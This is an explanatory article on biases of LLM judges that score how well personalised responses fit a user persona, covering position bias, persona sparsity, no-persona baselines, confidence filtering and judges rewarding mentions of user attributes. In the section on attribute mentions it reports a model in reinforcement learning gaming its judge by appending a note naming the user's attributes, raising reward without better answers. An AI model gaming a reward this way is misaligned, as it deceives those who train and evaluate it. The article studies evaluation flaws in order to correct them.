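# Biases of LLM judges when they score how well a response fits a user persona

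## What a judge is asked to do when it scores persona fit

A personalised language model adapts its answers to the user. It may use a form the user filled in, preferences they stated, or a summary of earlier conversations. Developers often use a second language model, the LLM judge, to check whether this adaptation helps the user. They give the judge a description of the user (the persona), the user's question and one or two responses. The judge then assesses persona fit, which is how well a response suits that user.

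Older methods of scoring text mostly need a correct answer for comparison, and persona fit usually doesn't have one. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) points out that people who use a chat assistant read responses and do not write them, so no reference text exists. There is also no way to check a response against a taste for brisk answers as directly as against a known allergy. *PGMem* (2026), a study of memory for personalised assistants, counts correct options on a multiple-choice benchmark and uses an LLM judge only for the two benchmarks that require free-form answers.

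Asking users to score responses instead is slow and expensive. Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, cite a review of 548 user-experience studies in which the median study had 20 participants. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, argue that a judge is practical because it scales, is internally consistent and costs little. They needed these advantages to compare generic and personalised responses from nine models on five datasets.

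### What goes in and what comes out

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two formats that evaluators still use. In single-answer grading, the judge reads a question and one response, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. The paper's prompts list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but they don't describe the user.

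In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) give the judge a user profile (age, education, religion and so on), a question and two answers, and ask which answer this user would most likely prefer. One version also asks for a certainty level from 1 to 100. Adding the user changes the wording of a judge prompt only slightly, but the judge now has to predict someone's taste from a description. Its verdict is a third-person rating, which is a guess about the user, whereas a first-person rating would come from the user.

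Scoring formats vary. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) uses a five-point scale from a strong preference for the generic response to a strong preference for the personalised one. *PGMem* adds up four yes-or-no checks into a score from 0 to 4.

Comparing every pair among *k* systems takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons per question, which grows quickly. Single grades avoid that, but they may miss subtle differences between two responses, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. In personalisation, often only the personalised and generic responses need to be compared, so the number of comparisons matters much less.

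### An invented example

In an invented example, the user is a nurse who works night shifts, runs marathons and prefers short answers. She asks how to sleep better, and the judge has four responses to score.

- A is generic, written without any information about her. "Keep a regular schedule and be in bed by eleven. Avoid coffee after lunch, put screens away an hour before bed, and keep the room cool, dark and quiet. Exercise helps, though not late in the evening. If you are still awake after twenty minutes, get up and read until you feel sleepy."
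- B begins "As a nurse and a runner, you should keep a regular schedule and be in bed by eleven", and goes on exactly as A does.
- C gives A's advice in a warm, familiar tone. It opens "I know how rough these sleepless stretches get for you, and you deserve a proper rest."
- D is a short plan for sleeping by day. "Go to bed soon after you get home, with blackout blinds and earplugs. Last coffee by 2 a.m. Run after you wake, not before bed."

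The user is on the ward at eleven in the evening, so she can't follow the advice in responses A, B and C. Only D adapts the advice to her life. D is also the shortest response, which she prefers, and it never uses the word "nurse".

A careless judge may well put B first, because B's "nurse" and "runner" match the persona's "nurse" and "marathons". The judge can match those words without thinking, but it has to make an inference to notice that "in bed by eleven" is useless to a night worker. Zhang and colleagues describe real responses much like B, which open with a phrase such as "Given your interest in machine learning..." but don't meaningfully adapt the content. C may win because the judge mistakes familiarity for knowledge of the user. Any of the three longer responses may beat D on length alone, and a judge may also favour a response from its own model family.

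That D suits her best is itself an inference from three facts. A real nurse might have tried blackout blinds years ago.

### Personalisation gain

A high score for a personalised response means little by itself, because a generic response to the same question might have scored just as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore define successful personalisation as improving on a generic response. The usual measure of this improvement is the personalisation gain, which is the personalised response's score minus the generic response's score, averaged over questions and users. When the judge instead picks the better of the two responses, the gain is the personalised response's win rate against the generic one, and 50% means no gain.

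Researchers report the gain from personalisation in several ways. Spohn and colleagues give the mean difference in score and the ratio of users whose personalised response scored higher to those whose personalised response scored lower, excluding ties. Kelley and Riedl make the same comparison for traits such as emotional validation, testing whether the judge picks the personalised response significantly more or less often than half the time. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026) uses the comparison in training, subtracting the reward of a non-personalised response from that of each personalised one so that the model learns to ignore the user's profile when using it does not help. The paper's stated reason is that non-personalised models outperform personalised ones in many cases.

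To see how a judge can report a gain that the user never receives, write each score as a sum:

score = real fit + bias + noise

Bias is a systematic push in the judge's verdicts that has nothing to do with what the user wants. Noise is variation without a consistent direction, of the kind that appears when the same judge marks the same response twice. Subtracting the generic response's score from the personalised one's gives:

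measured gain = difference in real fit + difference in bias + difference in noise

A judge that is equally generous to every response doesn't distort the measured gain from personalisation, because the generosity cancels. The gain is distorted when the judge favours something that personalised responses contain more of, and personalising systems tend to name the user's attributes and sound familiar. Suppose the judge gives A a 6, B an 8 and D a 7. The measured gain over A is 2 for B and 1 for D. B gives the nurse nothing that A did not, so B's whole gain is error, and a team that trusted these scores would ship the wrong system.

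Spohn and colleagues produced the same effect with a real judge. They gave a model, Qwen3.5-27B, 100 prompts and told it to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about any user. When the judge saw no persona either, this instruction raised its personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89 on a ten-point scale. When the judge saw a randomly drawn user profile, the score rose much less, from 4.87 to 5.48, even though its score for overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. General quality also affected the personalisation score. With the same kind of profile, the judge gave the larger model's ordinary output 4.87 and a much smaller model's 3.41, though neither model knew anything about the user. These results all come from one judge, gpt-oss-120b, so the effect sizes may not carry over to others.

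In the study by Zhang and colleagues, human annotators rated 54.6% of personalised responses no better than the generic ones, and every LLM judge gave higher ratings than the humans did. The annotators were judging on behalf of other people, so their ratings do not show how those users would have felt, but they do give reason to doubt the LLM judges' higher ratings.

The gain also depends on whether the judge is given the persona. Hong and colleagues had a judge trained on users' choices compare the same responses with and without the persona. It preferred the generic response in 62.5% of comparisons without the persona and 54.8% with it. Reports of a gain should therefore state which judge was used and what persona it was given.

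### Why pairwise comparisons run in both orders

More data reduces the noise in an estimate but not the bias. If a judge favors responses that contain the word "nurse", ten thousand of its comparisons will produce a very precise but wrong estimate.

Presentation order shows the difference well because it is easy to change and irrelevant to the user. Zheng and colleagues had one model answer each question twice, then asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time and favoured the first answer 30% of the time. Claude-v1 was consistent 23.8% of the time and favoured the first answer 75% of the time. The test was hard because some of the pairs were nearly indistinguishable even to people.

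Those models are old, but newer ones have the same problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertisements, tested eight judges and found that on average 31.4% of verdicts failed to carry over correctly when the order changed. The best judge failed on 24.4%. The direction of the effect is more consistent for some judges than for others. *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at comparisons of text summaries in which a judge's verdict depended on order. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases and chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one, which is nearly pure position bias. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142, split 68 to 38 with the rest following neither pattern, which is much closer to noise.

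*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias as how far the win rate for a given position was from 50%, and found that it ranged from 0.002 to 0.192 among 21 judges. A judge near the bottom of that range might still change its verdict often when the responses switch order, if changes favoring one position offset changes favoring the other. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in a pilot, where the net position bias was only 0.028 but 9.3% of verdicts changed when the responses switched order.

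Running each comparison twice deals with the net push. Hong and colleagues combine the two runs as

(p_ab + 1 − p_ba) / 2

where p_ab is the judge's support for the first response when *a* comes first, and p_ba is its support for the first response when *b* comes first. Suppose the judge's underlying support for *a* is 0.60 and coming first adds 0.10. Then p_ab is 0.70, p_ba is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, and the formula returns 0.60. Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule that counts a win only if the same response wins in both orders, and otherwise records a tie. Shuffling the order at random, as Kelley and Riedl do, is cheaper and balances the push across a large sample, but it leaves the evaluator unable to tell which individual verdicts were unstable.

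How inconsistent verdicts are counted can change the reported result. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on merging models for personalisation, reports an 88.4% win rate on a summarisation task against a baseline that merges the models uniformly. That figure covers only the comparisons with a clear winner. In the same setting, 34.9% of verdicts were inconsistent when the order of the responses was swapped. When ties and inconsistent verdicts count as half a win, the win rate drops to 74.0%, which is still a gain over the baseline.

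Swapping the order removes a push from order and nothing else. If the judge likes attribute mentions, B beats A from either position.

### Measures of agreement, and where the method came from

To find out whether a judge is any good, evaluators compare its verdicts with people's. Three measures do most of the work.

- Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Guessing already achieves 50% with two options and about 33% when a tie is a third option.
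- Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that chance would produce: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each verdict. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.
- Spearman correlation compares the order in which two raters rank the responses, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse. It ignores the level of the marks, so a judge that scores everything two points too high can still reach 1.

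Kappa is often much lower than percentage agreement because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a user each choose the personalised response in 80% of comparisons, they would agree 68% of the time even if their choices were independent (0.8² + 0.2²). Actual agreement of 80% then gives a kappa of only 0.375. A judge that nearly always picks the personalised response can therefore reach a fairly high percentage agreement while giving the evaluator very little information.

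Confidence in LLM judges comes largely from one result on MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023. They collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, and people remembered the result as "over 80% agreement". These figures exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. When both were included, with the changed verdicts counted as ties, first-turn agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans.

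Agreement also rose from 70% when the competing models were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. A personalised and a generic response often come from the same model, so agreement on such pairs is probably closer to 70%.

Dong and colleagues observe that personalisation researchers adopted the method anyway, often without adequate validation. MT-Bench had included some role-play, but only with personas as thin as "imagine you are a doctor". When Dong and colleagues compared judges' two-way choices with those recorded by users themselves, agreement was closer to 70%. *The Severance Problem* (2026), which gives its judge a profile of the person and a list of claims to check, still follows the 2023 protocol, but it also sensibly hides from the judge which prompting condition produced each response.

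## Checking that the persona holds enough information to judge from

Even an unbiased judge will make wrong predictions if the persona contains too little relevant information about the user's preferences. Dong and colleagues call this problem persona sparsity. In their example, knowing only that someone is a doctor reveals very little about which drinks they like. Sparsity depends on the question as well as the persona. Three facts about the night-shift nurse were enough to choose between sleep plans, but they would be almost useless for choosing a novel for her to take on holiday.

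Adding more facts to a persona does not reliably help. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hu and Collier that persona variables usually explain less than 10% of the variance in how people label text. It also cites work by Luz de Araujo and colleagues in which irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, lowered a model's performance by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with objectively correct answers. The size of the harm may differ where the answer is a matter of taste.

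### Four datasets with known answers

Dong and colleagues measured the agreement of about 70% in tests with four datasets and four judges. The task differed between datasets, but the judge always saw a persona and two texts, one of which the person had chosen or written, so guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | What the judge had to pick | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
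| Personal Reddit | the text this person wrote | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| PRISM | the chatbot response this person rated higher | 72.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA | the survey answer this person gave | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Empathetic Conversations | the essay this person wrote about a news article | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.9% |

Only PRISM resembles an evaluation of persona fit. It contains conversations between chatbots and 1,500 people in 75 countries, who rated the chatbots' responses. Dong and colleagues took the first 1,000 samples and removed refusals, near-ties and any responses the judge model had written. OpinionQA comes from Pew Research surveys. Dong and colleagues drew one two-option question from each of its 15 topics, with 200 respondents per question.

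Personal Reddit is easy for a judge because its compilers designed it to test whether a model can work out someone's attributes from their posts, so one of the two texts usually reflects the persona and the other doesn't. If the persona loves the outdoors, and one text is about hiking while the other is about watching films at home, the judge only has to match the hiking text to the persona. Dong and colleagues say that this is closer to checking whether one text follows from another than to predicting a preference. A team that validated its judge on data like this would learn that the judge can spot a matching attribute. In the nurse example, that skill would lead a judge to choose response B, which mentions her job but changes nothing else in the answer.

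The easy dataset also flatters the average. GPT-4 scored 72.5% over all four datasets and about 65% over the other three.

Empathetic Conversations is hard to judge because its articles were upsetting by design, and most people reacted to them in similar ways. The persona gave demographics and personality traits, which did little to distinguish one sad essay from another. Letting the judges declare a tie didn't solve this, because they rarely did. With the tie option, GPT-4 scored 41.7% on these essays, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options.

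Some of the sparsity was avoidable. The PRISM personas listed age, sex, race, country, employment, education, marital status and religion. PRISM participants had also written a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a chatbot. That seems far more relevant, but Dong and colleagues don't list it among their variables.

### Asking the judge how sure it is

If a judge can tell when a persona has too little information, the evaluator can set those cases aside. To identify such cases, Dong and colleagues asked judges for a certainty level. In their prompt, 1–20 meant that the profile gave little or no evidence, and 81–100 meant direct and explicit evidence. They set the threshold for high certainty at 80.

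GPT-4 judged cases above the certainty threshold more accurately than the rest. Its accuracy was 90.8% against 70.3% on PRISM, and 80.4% against 60.2% on OpinionQA. But only 120 of 991 cases passed the threshold on PRISM, 480 of 3,015 on OpinionQA and 4 of 506 on Empathetic Conversations. The paper's headline result, accuracy above 80% on high-certainty samples, therefore covers about one in eight PRISM cases and one in six OpinionQA cases.

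A threshold of 80 also meant something different for each judge. GPT-3.5 rated 2,890 of its 2,992 OpinionQA verdicts above 80, and was right slightly less often on those (56.8%) than on the rest (57.8%). Command R+ rated only two OpinionQA verdicts above 80. An evaluator who applied the paper's threshold to another model would not know what it selected.

Dong and colleagues then removed parts of the persona to see whether certainty fell as it should. On OpinionQA, cutting the persona to location, education and ethnicity halved GPT-4's high-certainty cases, from 480 to 239. With only one of those features, at most 26 cases were high-certainty, under 1% of the total. Accuracy fell much less, from 63% with the full persona to 61% with three features and 58% with education alone. GPT-4's certainty therefore fell when information was missing, but it seems to have depended more on how much persona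 information the model had than on how much that information improved accuracy.

The same test on PRISM is harder to trust because the results in two versions of the paper are hard to reconcile. In the published version, no PRISM case passed the threshold when GPT-4 was given one feature, and overall accuracy dropped to about 60%. In an earlier version, Dong and colleagues used religion as the single feature, and 92 cases passed, with overall accuracy near 73%, although religion is not an obvious guide to which chatbot response someone will like. They don't explain the difference in either version.

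### Would a person do any better?

A judge's low accuracy might come from the judge itself or from a persona that holds too little information. To separate the two causes, Dong and colleagues gave 300 of the OpinionQA cases to 30 people in the United States, with the same instructions that GPT-4 received. Three people judged each case as third-person raters. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time, a difference of three cases. Individual raters were right 59.6% of the time, and any two of them agreed on only about 60% of cases.

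People and GPT-4 reason differently but performed about equally well, which is decent evidence that the persona limited them both. A stronger judge might find clues that both missed, but no judge can infer a preference from a profile that has no bearing on it.

Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 beat the annotators on high-certainty cases, 79.2% to 71.4%. The comparison is weak because chance could easily produce the difference between 38 correct out of 48 and 30 out of 42, and because GPT-4 and the annotators were each scored only on the cases they themselves had rated as high-certainty.

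### Running the judge without the persona

The most informative check is also the cheapest. Give the judge the same question and the same two responses, leave out the persona, and see how much accuracy remains. Dong and colleagues put this no-persona baseline in an appendix. (Its caption attributes the runs to Command R+, but the figures with the persona match GPT-4's.)

| Dataset | With persona | Without persona | Difference |
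|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 72.8% | 68.5% | 4.3 points |
| OpinionQA | 63.5% | 57.5% | 6.0 points |
| Empathetic Conversations | 59.1% | 49.8% | 9.3 points |

On PRISM, the judge was 72.8% accurate with the persona and 68.5% accurate when it knew nothing about the user, compared with 50% for guessing. Some chatbot responses are better than others and most people prefer them, so the 72.8% mostly reflects the judge's ability to recognise a good answer. The persona contributed most to accuracy on Empathetic Conversations, the dataset with the lowest overall score, because the judge had nothing else to base its decision on there.

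Accuracy can be high even where the persona adds little, so the baseline is also needed to tell whether the persona helped. In the 2026 study *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, models answered surveys in the role of described people. Performance was best, at about 0.75, on questions where answers varied little and for respondents with common answer patterns. In those cases a model could do well by giving everyone the majority answer. Fröhling and colleagues expected the persona to help most where answers vary a lot, since the model's default answer already suits questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

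Removing pairs with an obvious winner can give a cleaner test. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) kept only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. On the remaining PRISM pairs, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.4% with no persona and 53.9% with demographics and the prompt from Dong and colleagues, a difference within the margin of error. Two smaller Llama models gained 1.3 and 3.3 points from the demographics. Showing the 70B model examples of the user's past choices raised its score to 57.8%, so those choices carried information that the demographics lacked.

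Ryan and colleagues also found a high baseline on pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% with no information about the user, and slightly less with a persona. They suspect the baseline was high because Google tuned the model on this public data. Without the baseline, an evaluator would have attributed the whole result to the persona.

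A no-persona run is an imperfect control because it also shortens the prompt and changes the task. Giving the judge somebody else's information avoids this. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed judges an annotator's earlier verdicts and asked them to predict that annotator's next one, out of three options. On helpfulness, accuracy was 51.5% with the annotator's own examples and 47.1% with other annotators' examples. On harmlessness, the figures were 47.7% and 45.0%. The judges learned something about the individual, but it raised their accuracy by only a few percentage points. On average they did no better than a rule that always predicts the annotator's most common verdict.

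### A benchmark that works without the user

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to build pairs of responses that differ only in how well they suit one person. They took 2,830 questions users had posted, each with that user's earlier posts and a rubric, which is a list of about five points the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote two responses to each question, each up to 100 words long. The prompt for the "chosen" response gave the rubric as points to cover, while the prompt for the "rejected" response gave the same rubric as points to avoid.

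Ma and colleagues had human annotators rate every response from 1 to 5, and had the responses the annotators criticised rewritten. Across three subject areas, the chosen responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for covering the user's points and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49, so the construction produced the intended difference.

They then tested 22 reward models, which score responses, usually to train another model. Some were general LLMs acting as judges. In the main test, the 17 off-the-shelf models saw nothing about the user, but some of the five that Ma and colleagues trained received user context. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the off-the-shelf models, did best, picking the chosen response 75.94% of the time on lifestyle questions, 75.51% on society and 72.36% on arts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 67% to 74% and GPT-5.1 from 65% to 71%.

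Ma and colleagues' figure of 75.94% is a no-persona baseline. They present it as a sign that current models struggle with personalisation, but a model that knows nothing about the user cannot personalise. The baseline is high, since it would be close to 50% if the pairs differed only in personal fit.

#### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal rubrics and what everybody wants from an answer. The overlap can be large, as in their example of a doctoral student who asks whether to tell a supervisor about being bored with the project. One item in the rubric is communication with the supervisor. The chosen response recommends an open conversation. The rejected response, written to avoid that item, advises the student to shift the research towards a more interesting discipline and never says whether to tell the supervisor. A judge can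 see which response answers the question without reading the student's earlier posts.

The human ratings fit this reading. Rejected responses also scored lower on general quality, by 0.40 to 0.67 points on helpfulness, 0.34 to 0.48 on relevance and 0.27 to 0.39 on factual accuracy. Ma and colleagues describe both sets as similarly good, and the rejected responses do score above 4 on a five-point scale. But a small, consistent difference is enough for a judge choosing between two responses. We can't tell from the ratings how much of the judges' accuracy this difference explains. The annotators had the rubric in front of them, so they may have given a response lower helpfulness ratings because it ignored the user's points. Gemini 3 Flash also did best on lifestyle, the subject with the smallest helpfulness gap. A direct test would be to recompute accuracy on only the pairs with equal helpfulness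 and relevance ratings.

Style may also give away the answer. Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers that could not use the content of the responses. One counted function words such as "the" and "of", and the other used features such as sentence length and punctuation. Their accuracy was between 61% and 65%. Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably separate the pairs, but 65% is well above chance. On arts questions, 9 of the 17 off-the-shelf models scored below the function-word classifier. This comparison slightly favors the classifier, because it had trained on pairs from the benchmark and the models had not.

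The paraphrase test is a better argument for the benchmark. When another model reworded every response, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so they weren't relying on particular phrases. But paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so a response that avoids the question will still avoid it after rewording.

Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1% when it saw the actual rubric. Ma and colleagues treat the gap of more than 20 points between this and 75.94% as room for better personalisation, but some of it may be impossible to close. The same rubric had shaped both responses, so the high score mainly confirms that the writing model followed its instructions. Their rubric-reading judge also agreed with human raters on 97.5% of pairs, but this result has the same limit because the raters had the rubric too. A real judge would have to infer the rubric from a user's old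 posts, and nobody has measured how much of it those posts contain. This is the same problem as persona sparsity, even though the benchmark's profiles are rich.

#### Raw profiles and the planner

The reward models performed worse on average when the prompt included the user's ten most relevant earlier posts. Ma and colleagues say this is because the models had trained on questions and responses without such history, and because the posts concern other questions, so a model has to work out what they imply for the current one.

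As a remedy, they trained a separate model, the planner, on questions and profiles for which the true rubric was known. Given a new question and profile, the planner lists the points that the user probably wants covered. The reward model then receives this list instead of the posts. With the list, accuracy recovered and in many cases rose above its level without a profile.

It is unclear how much of that recovery comes from the user's profile. The planner was trained on thousands of rubrics of the same kind as those behind the test pairs, so it may have learned what a good answer to a given type of question usually covers. Testing the planner with only the question, or with another user's posts, would show how much the profile adds, but Ma and colleagues report neither test.

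Training the reward models to use a profile gave mixed results. Adding the profile helped in 12 of 15 combinations of method and subject with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one, where one method lost more than six points. The comparison is imperfect because, for two of the five methods, the version labelled as having no profile still received some user context.

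### Running the check

An evaluator can test this on a few hundred comparisons for which users have recorded their own choice, running the judge on each under three conditions: with the user's persona, with no persona, and with the persona of a randomly chosen other user. Each condition should be run with the two responses in both orders. The persona's contribution is the accuracy with the right persona minus the higher of the other two accuracies. If that difference is close to zero, the score measures general quality, even if the prompt specifies fit to the persona. The evaluator can then improve the persona, for example by adding past choices or turning a long history into criteria, or exclude the kinds of question for which the persona has no relevant information.

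An evaluator with no data on users' actual choices can still count how many verdicts change when the persona changes, and compare that with how many change when the judge is rerun on the same inputs. If changing the persona alters no more verdicts than a rerun does, the persona has no detectable effect. Even if it alters many more, that doesn't show that the persona helps, since the changes can make the verdicts worse.

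The next step is the certainty filter. Newer models state their certainty more accurately than those of 2024, at least on some tasks. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) used a prompt that warned judges they had been overconfident and asked them to argue both sides before answering. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 8.9% to 3.8%. Hsiao's judges rated single responses for qualities such as factual faithfulness, so the prompt still needs testing on persona fit.

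A recent model can still give an answer when it lacks the information it needs. In a test from *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna was asked to choose a legal holding when none of the options was correct, which is a little like judging from an empty persona. It chose one anyway in 60% of cases, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Rejecting answers with confidence below 0.90 removed many of these errors, but finding that threshold took labelled data. A persona judge's threshold should likewise be chosen on one part of the user-labelled sample, separately for each judge model, and checked on the rest.

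Researchers should also report the share of cases that the filter dropped next to the accuracy on those it kept, because a filter can drop most of the cases. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), a confidence threshold of 0.95 gave 86.7% accuracy on pairwise comparisons and kept 38% of them. On ratings of single responses, the same threshold gave 69.3% accuracy and kept 1.7%. A curve of accuracy against the share of cases kept is better than a single point because it shows how both would change at other thresholds. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses such curves to compare methods.

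The cases that remain after filtering also differ from those removed. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found 92.8% agreement with human annotators where its judge was most certain, but cautions that such a cutoff probably favours easier cases. In personalisation, the easy cases are likely to be those where a response visibly matches the persona, so the filter may leave a higher share of comparisons in which the judge is rewarding a matched word. An evaluator comparing several systems should score them all on the same retained questions, or each system will be judged on the cases that happen to suit it.

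Suppose that 150 of 1,000 comparisons pass the filter and the personalised response wins 105 of them, a win rate of 70% among those 150. If the other 850 would have split evenly, the win rate over all 1,000 is 53%. Only the 53% describes how the system does for its users as a whole, and it depends on the assumed even split in the 850 cases that the judge couldn't decide.

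## Testing whether the judge rewards mentions of the user's attributes

A judge scoring persona fit has to find evidence that a response suits the particular user. The easiest shortcut is to look for an attribute mention, an explicit reference to something in the persona. Mentions are also very easy for the model writing the response to add.

A persona judge always sees the question next to the user's details, which encourages it to reward responses just for mentioning those details. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that people and models who see the two together often assume they must use the details. Their benchmark, RPEval, pairs everyday questions with user preferences that may or may not apply.

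Some scoring criteria explicitly reward mentions of the user's attributes. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to score answers from 1 to 5 on preference awareness, preference alignment and answer quality. The awareness criterion is based on the assumption that a model aware of a preference will mention it. This is a sensible way to test memory over a long conversation, because a model could otherwise give a suitable answer by luck, but it would be a misleading measure of fit. Response D, the daytime sleep plan for the night-shift nurse, never names her job, so it could score low on awareness and high on alignment. Guo and colleagues report alignment separately, but an average of the three scores would still reward the mention.

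When a judge rewards mentions of the user's attributes, models trained on its scores learn to exploit this. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one such failure, which led to *Critique-Post-Edit* methods. The model in training began following its answer with a short note that named the user's attributes. Its reward rose significantly while the answers improved little. The paper's remedy was a judge that must write a short critique before it gives a score. The same problem can develop more slowly when a team uses a judge only to choose between finished systems, since the team may keep choosing whichever system mentions the most attributes.

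### Which attributes people and models consider relevant

Zhang and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of people and judges on this problem. They first asked which attributes should affect a response. The attributes came from 47 real users of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The 41 prompts came from a separate dataset, so these users had not written them. A model discarded user-prompt pairs with too few plausible attributes, and then three annotators and five language models judged almost 4,000 combinations of attribute and prompt. They were told to answer yes if the attribute would change the response in any way, including its tone or choice of examples.

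Each annotator answered yes for about 20% of attributes, while the models answered yes for 40–60%. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.43 among the annotators, 0.60 among the models, and 0.30 between annotators and models. The models' answers reflect a common standard that differs from the human one, so combining answers from several models would not remove the error.

Part of the difference may come from the words "in any way" in the instruction. When a prompt asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, a small Qwen model marked the attribute "creative individual" as relevant because the answer could refer to creative processes. A literal reading of the instruction allows that. Still, more than 60% of the attributes the models selected were ones that most annotators had rejected, and an evaluator wants to know what people would find useful.

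The true difference could also be larger than the reported one. According to a caption in the paper, the annotation screen showed the models' votes "for reference". If the annotators saw those votes while deciding, their judgments probably became more similar to the models' and to each other's.

Shared vocabulary was a poor guide to relevance. BM25, a standard search method that matches words, scored 0.243 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect selection. Matching by similarity of meaning scored 0.384, and the best of the five models scored 0.515. Zhang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt barely helped, but training the small Qwen model on the annotators' labels raised its F1 from 0.417 to 0.641. This shows that restraint can be learned, at least for these annotators and this kind of question.

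### How annotators and judges rated the responses

Zhang and colleagues then had the same five models write personalised responses, giving the models only the attributes that most annotators had marked as relevant. This was a favourable test, because a deployed system would have to select the attributes itself. The annotators compared each personalised response with a generic one, in random order, and gave a rating from 1 to 5 for each attribute, where 3 means no preference. They rated 80 pairs of responses, which made 367 combinations of pair and attribute.

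People rated 54.6% of the personalised responses 3 or lower, meaning no better than the generic ones. The five models also acted as judges. Their results are below, along with their precision and recall on the relevance task. Precision is the share of the attributes a model selected that people also chose, and recall is the share of the attributes people chose that the model also selected.

| Rater | Relevance precision | Relevance recall | Mean rating of personalised responses | Correlation with human ratings |
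|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | – | – | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.36 | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.35 | 0.83 | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.98 | 4.02 | 0.38 |

On average, people rated the gain at 0.18 above the neutral point of 3, while the judges rated it at 0.41 to 1.02 above, roughly two to six times as much.

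Llama has both the highest correlation with people and the most inflated mean. Both can be true because Spearman correlation depends only on how the scores are ranked, not on their level. An evaluator who chose a judge by correlation alone would therefore pick the one that most overstates the benefit of personalisation. The paper's text describes proprietary judges as closer to people than open-weight ones, but Llama's correlation contradicts this.

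The annotators did not agree closely with each other either, with an average correlation of 0.325. The best judges' correlations are about as high, but they are easier to achieve because they are with the average of three annotators, which is less noisy than one person's ratings. If a fourth annotator agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other, the fourth's correlation with their average would be about 0.44 by a standard formula, which is higher than any of the five judges reached. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings, and these reached only about 0.3.

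### The rating gap for explicit mentions

To find out whether mentions explained the inflated scores, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 flag every response that explicitly mentioned a relevant attribute. For each judge they then calculated

mention gap = mean rating of responses with a mention − mean rating of responses without one

The annotators' gap was 0.03, close to zero. Several open-weight judges had clearly positive gaps. GPT-5.4's gap was −0.07, near the annotators'. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of −0.39 and was the only judge to penalize mentions significantly. That is also an error, because a judge that penalizes mentions when people are indifferent to them will undervalue a system that names the user's attributes and also gives good advice.

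The human figure is imprecise. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point and mentions divide the 367 ratings evenly, the margin of error on the gap is at least ±0.2 points, and larger after accounting for multiple ratings of the same pair of responses. The study could therefore have missed a slight preference for or against mentions among the annotators.

The gap is also observational, and responses that mention the user's attributes differ from the others in other ways. Some questions invite both a mention and real adaptation, such as a request for a recipe from a user with a nut allergy. A judge that rewarded only the adaptation would then still show a positive gap.

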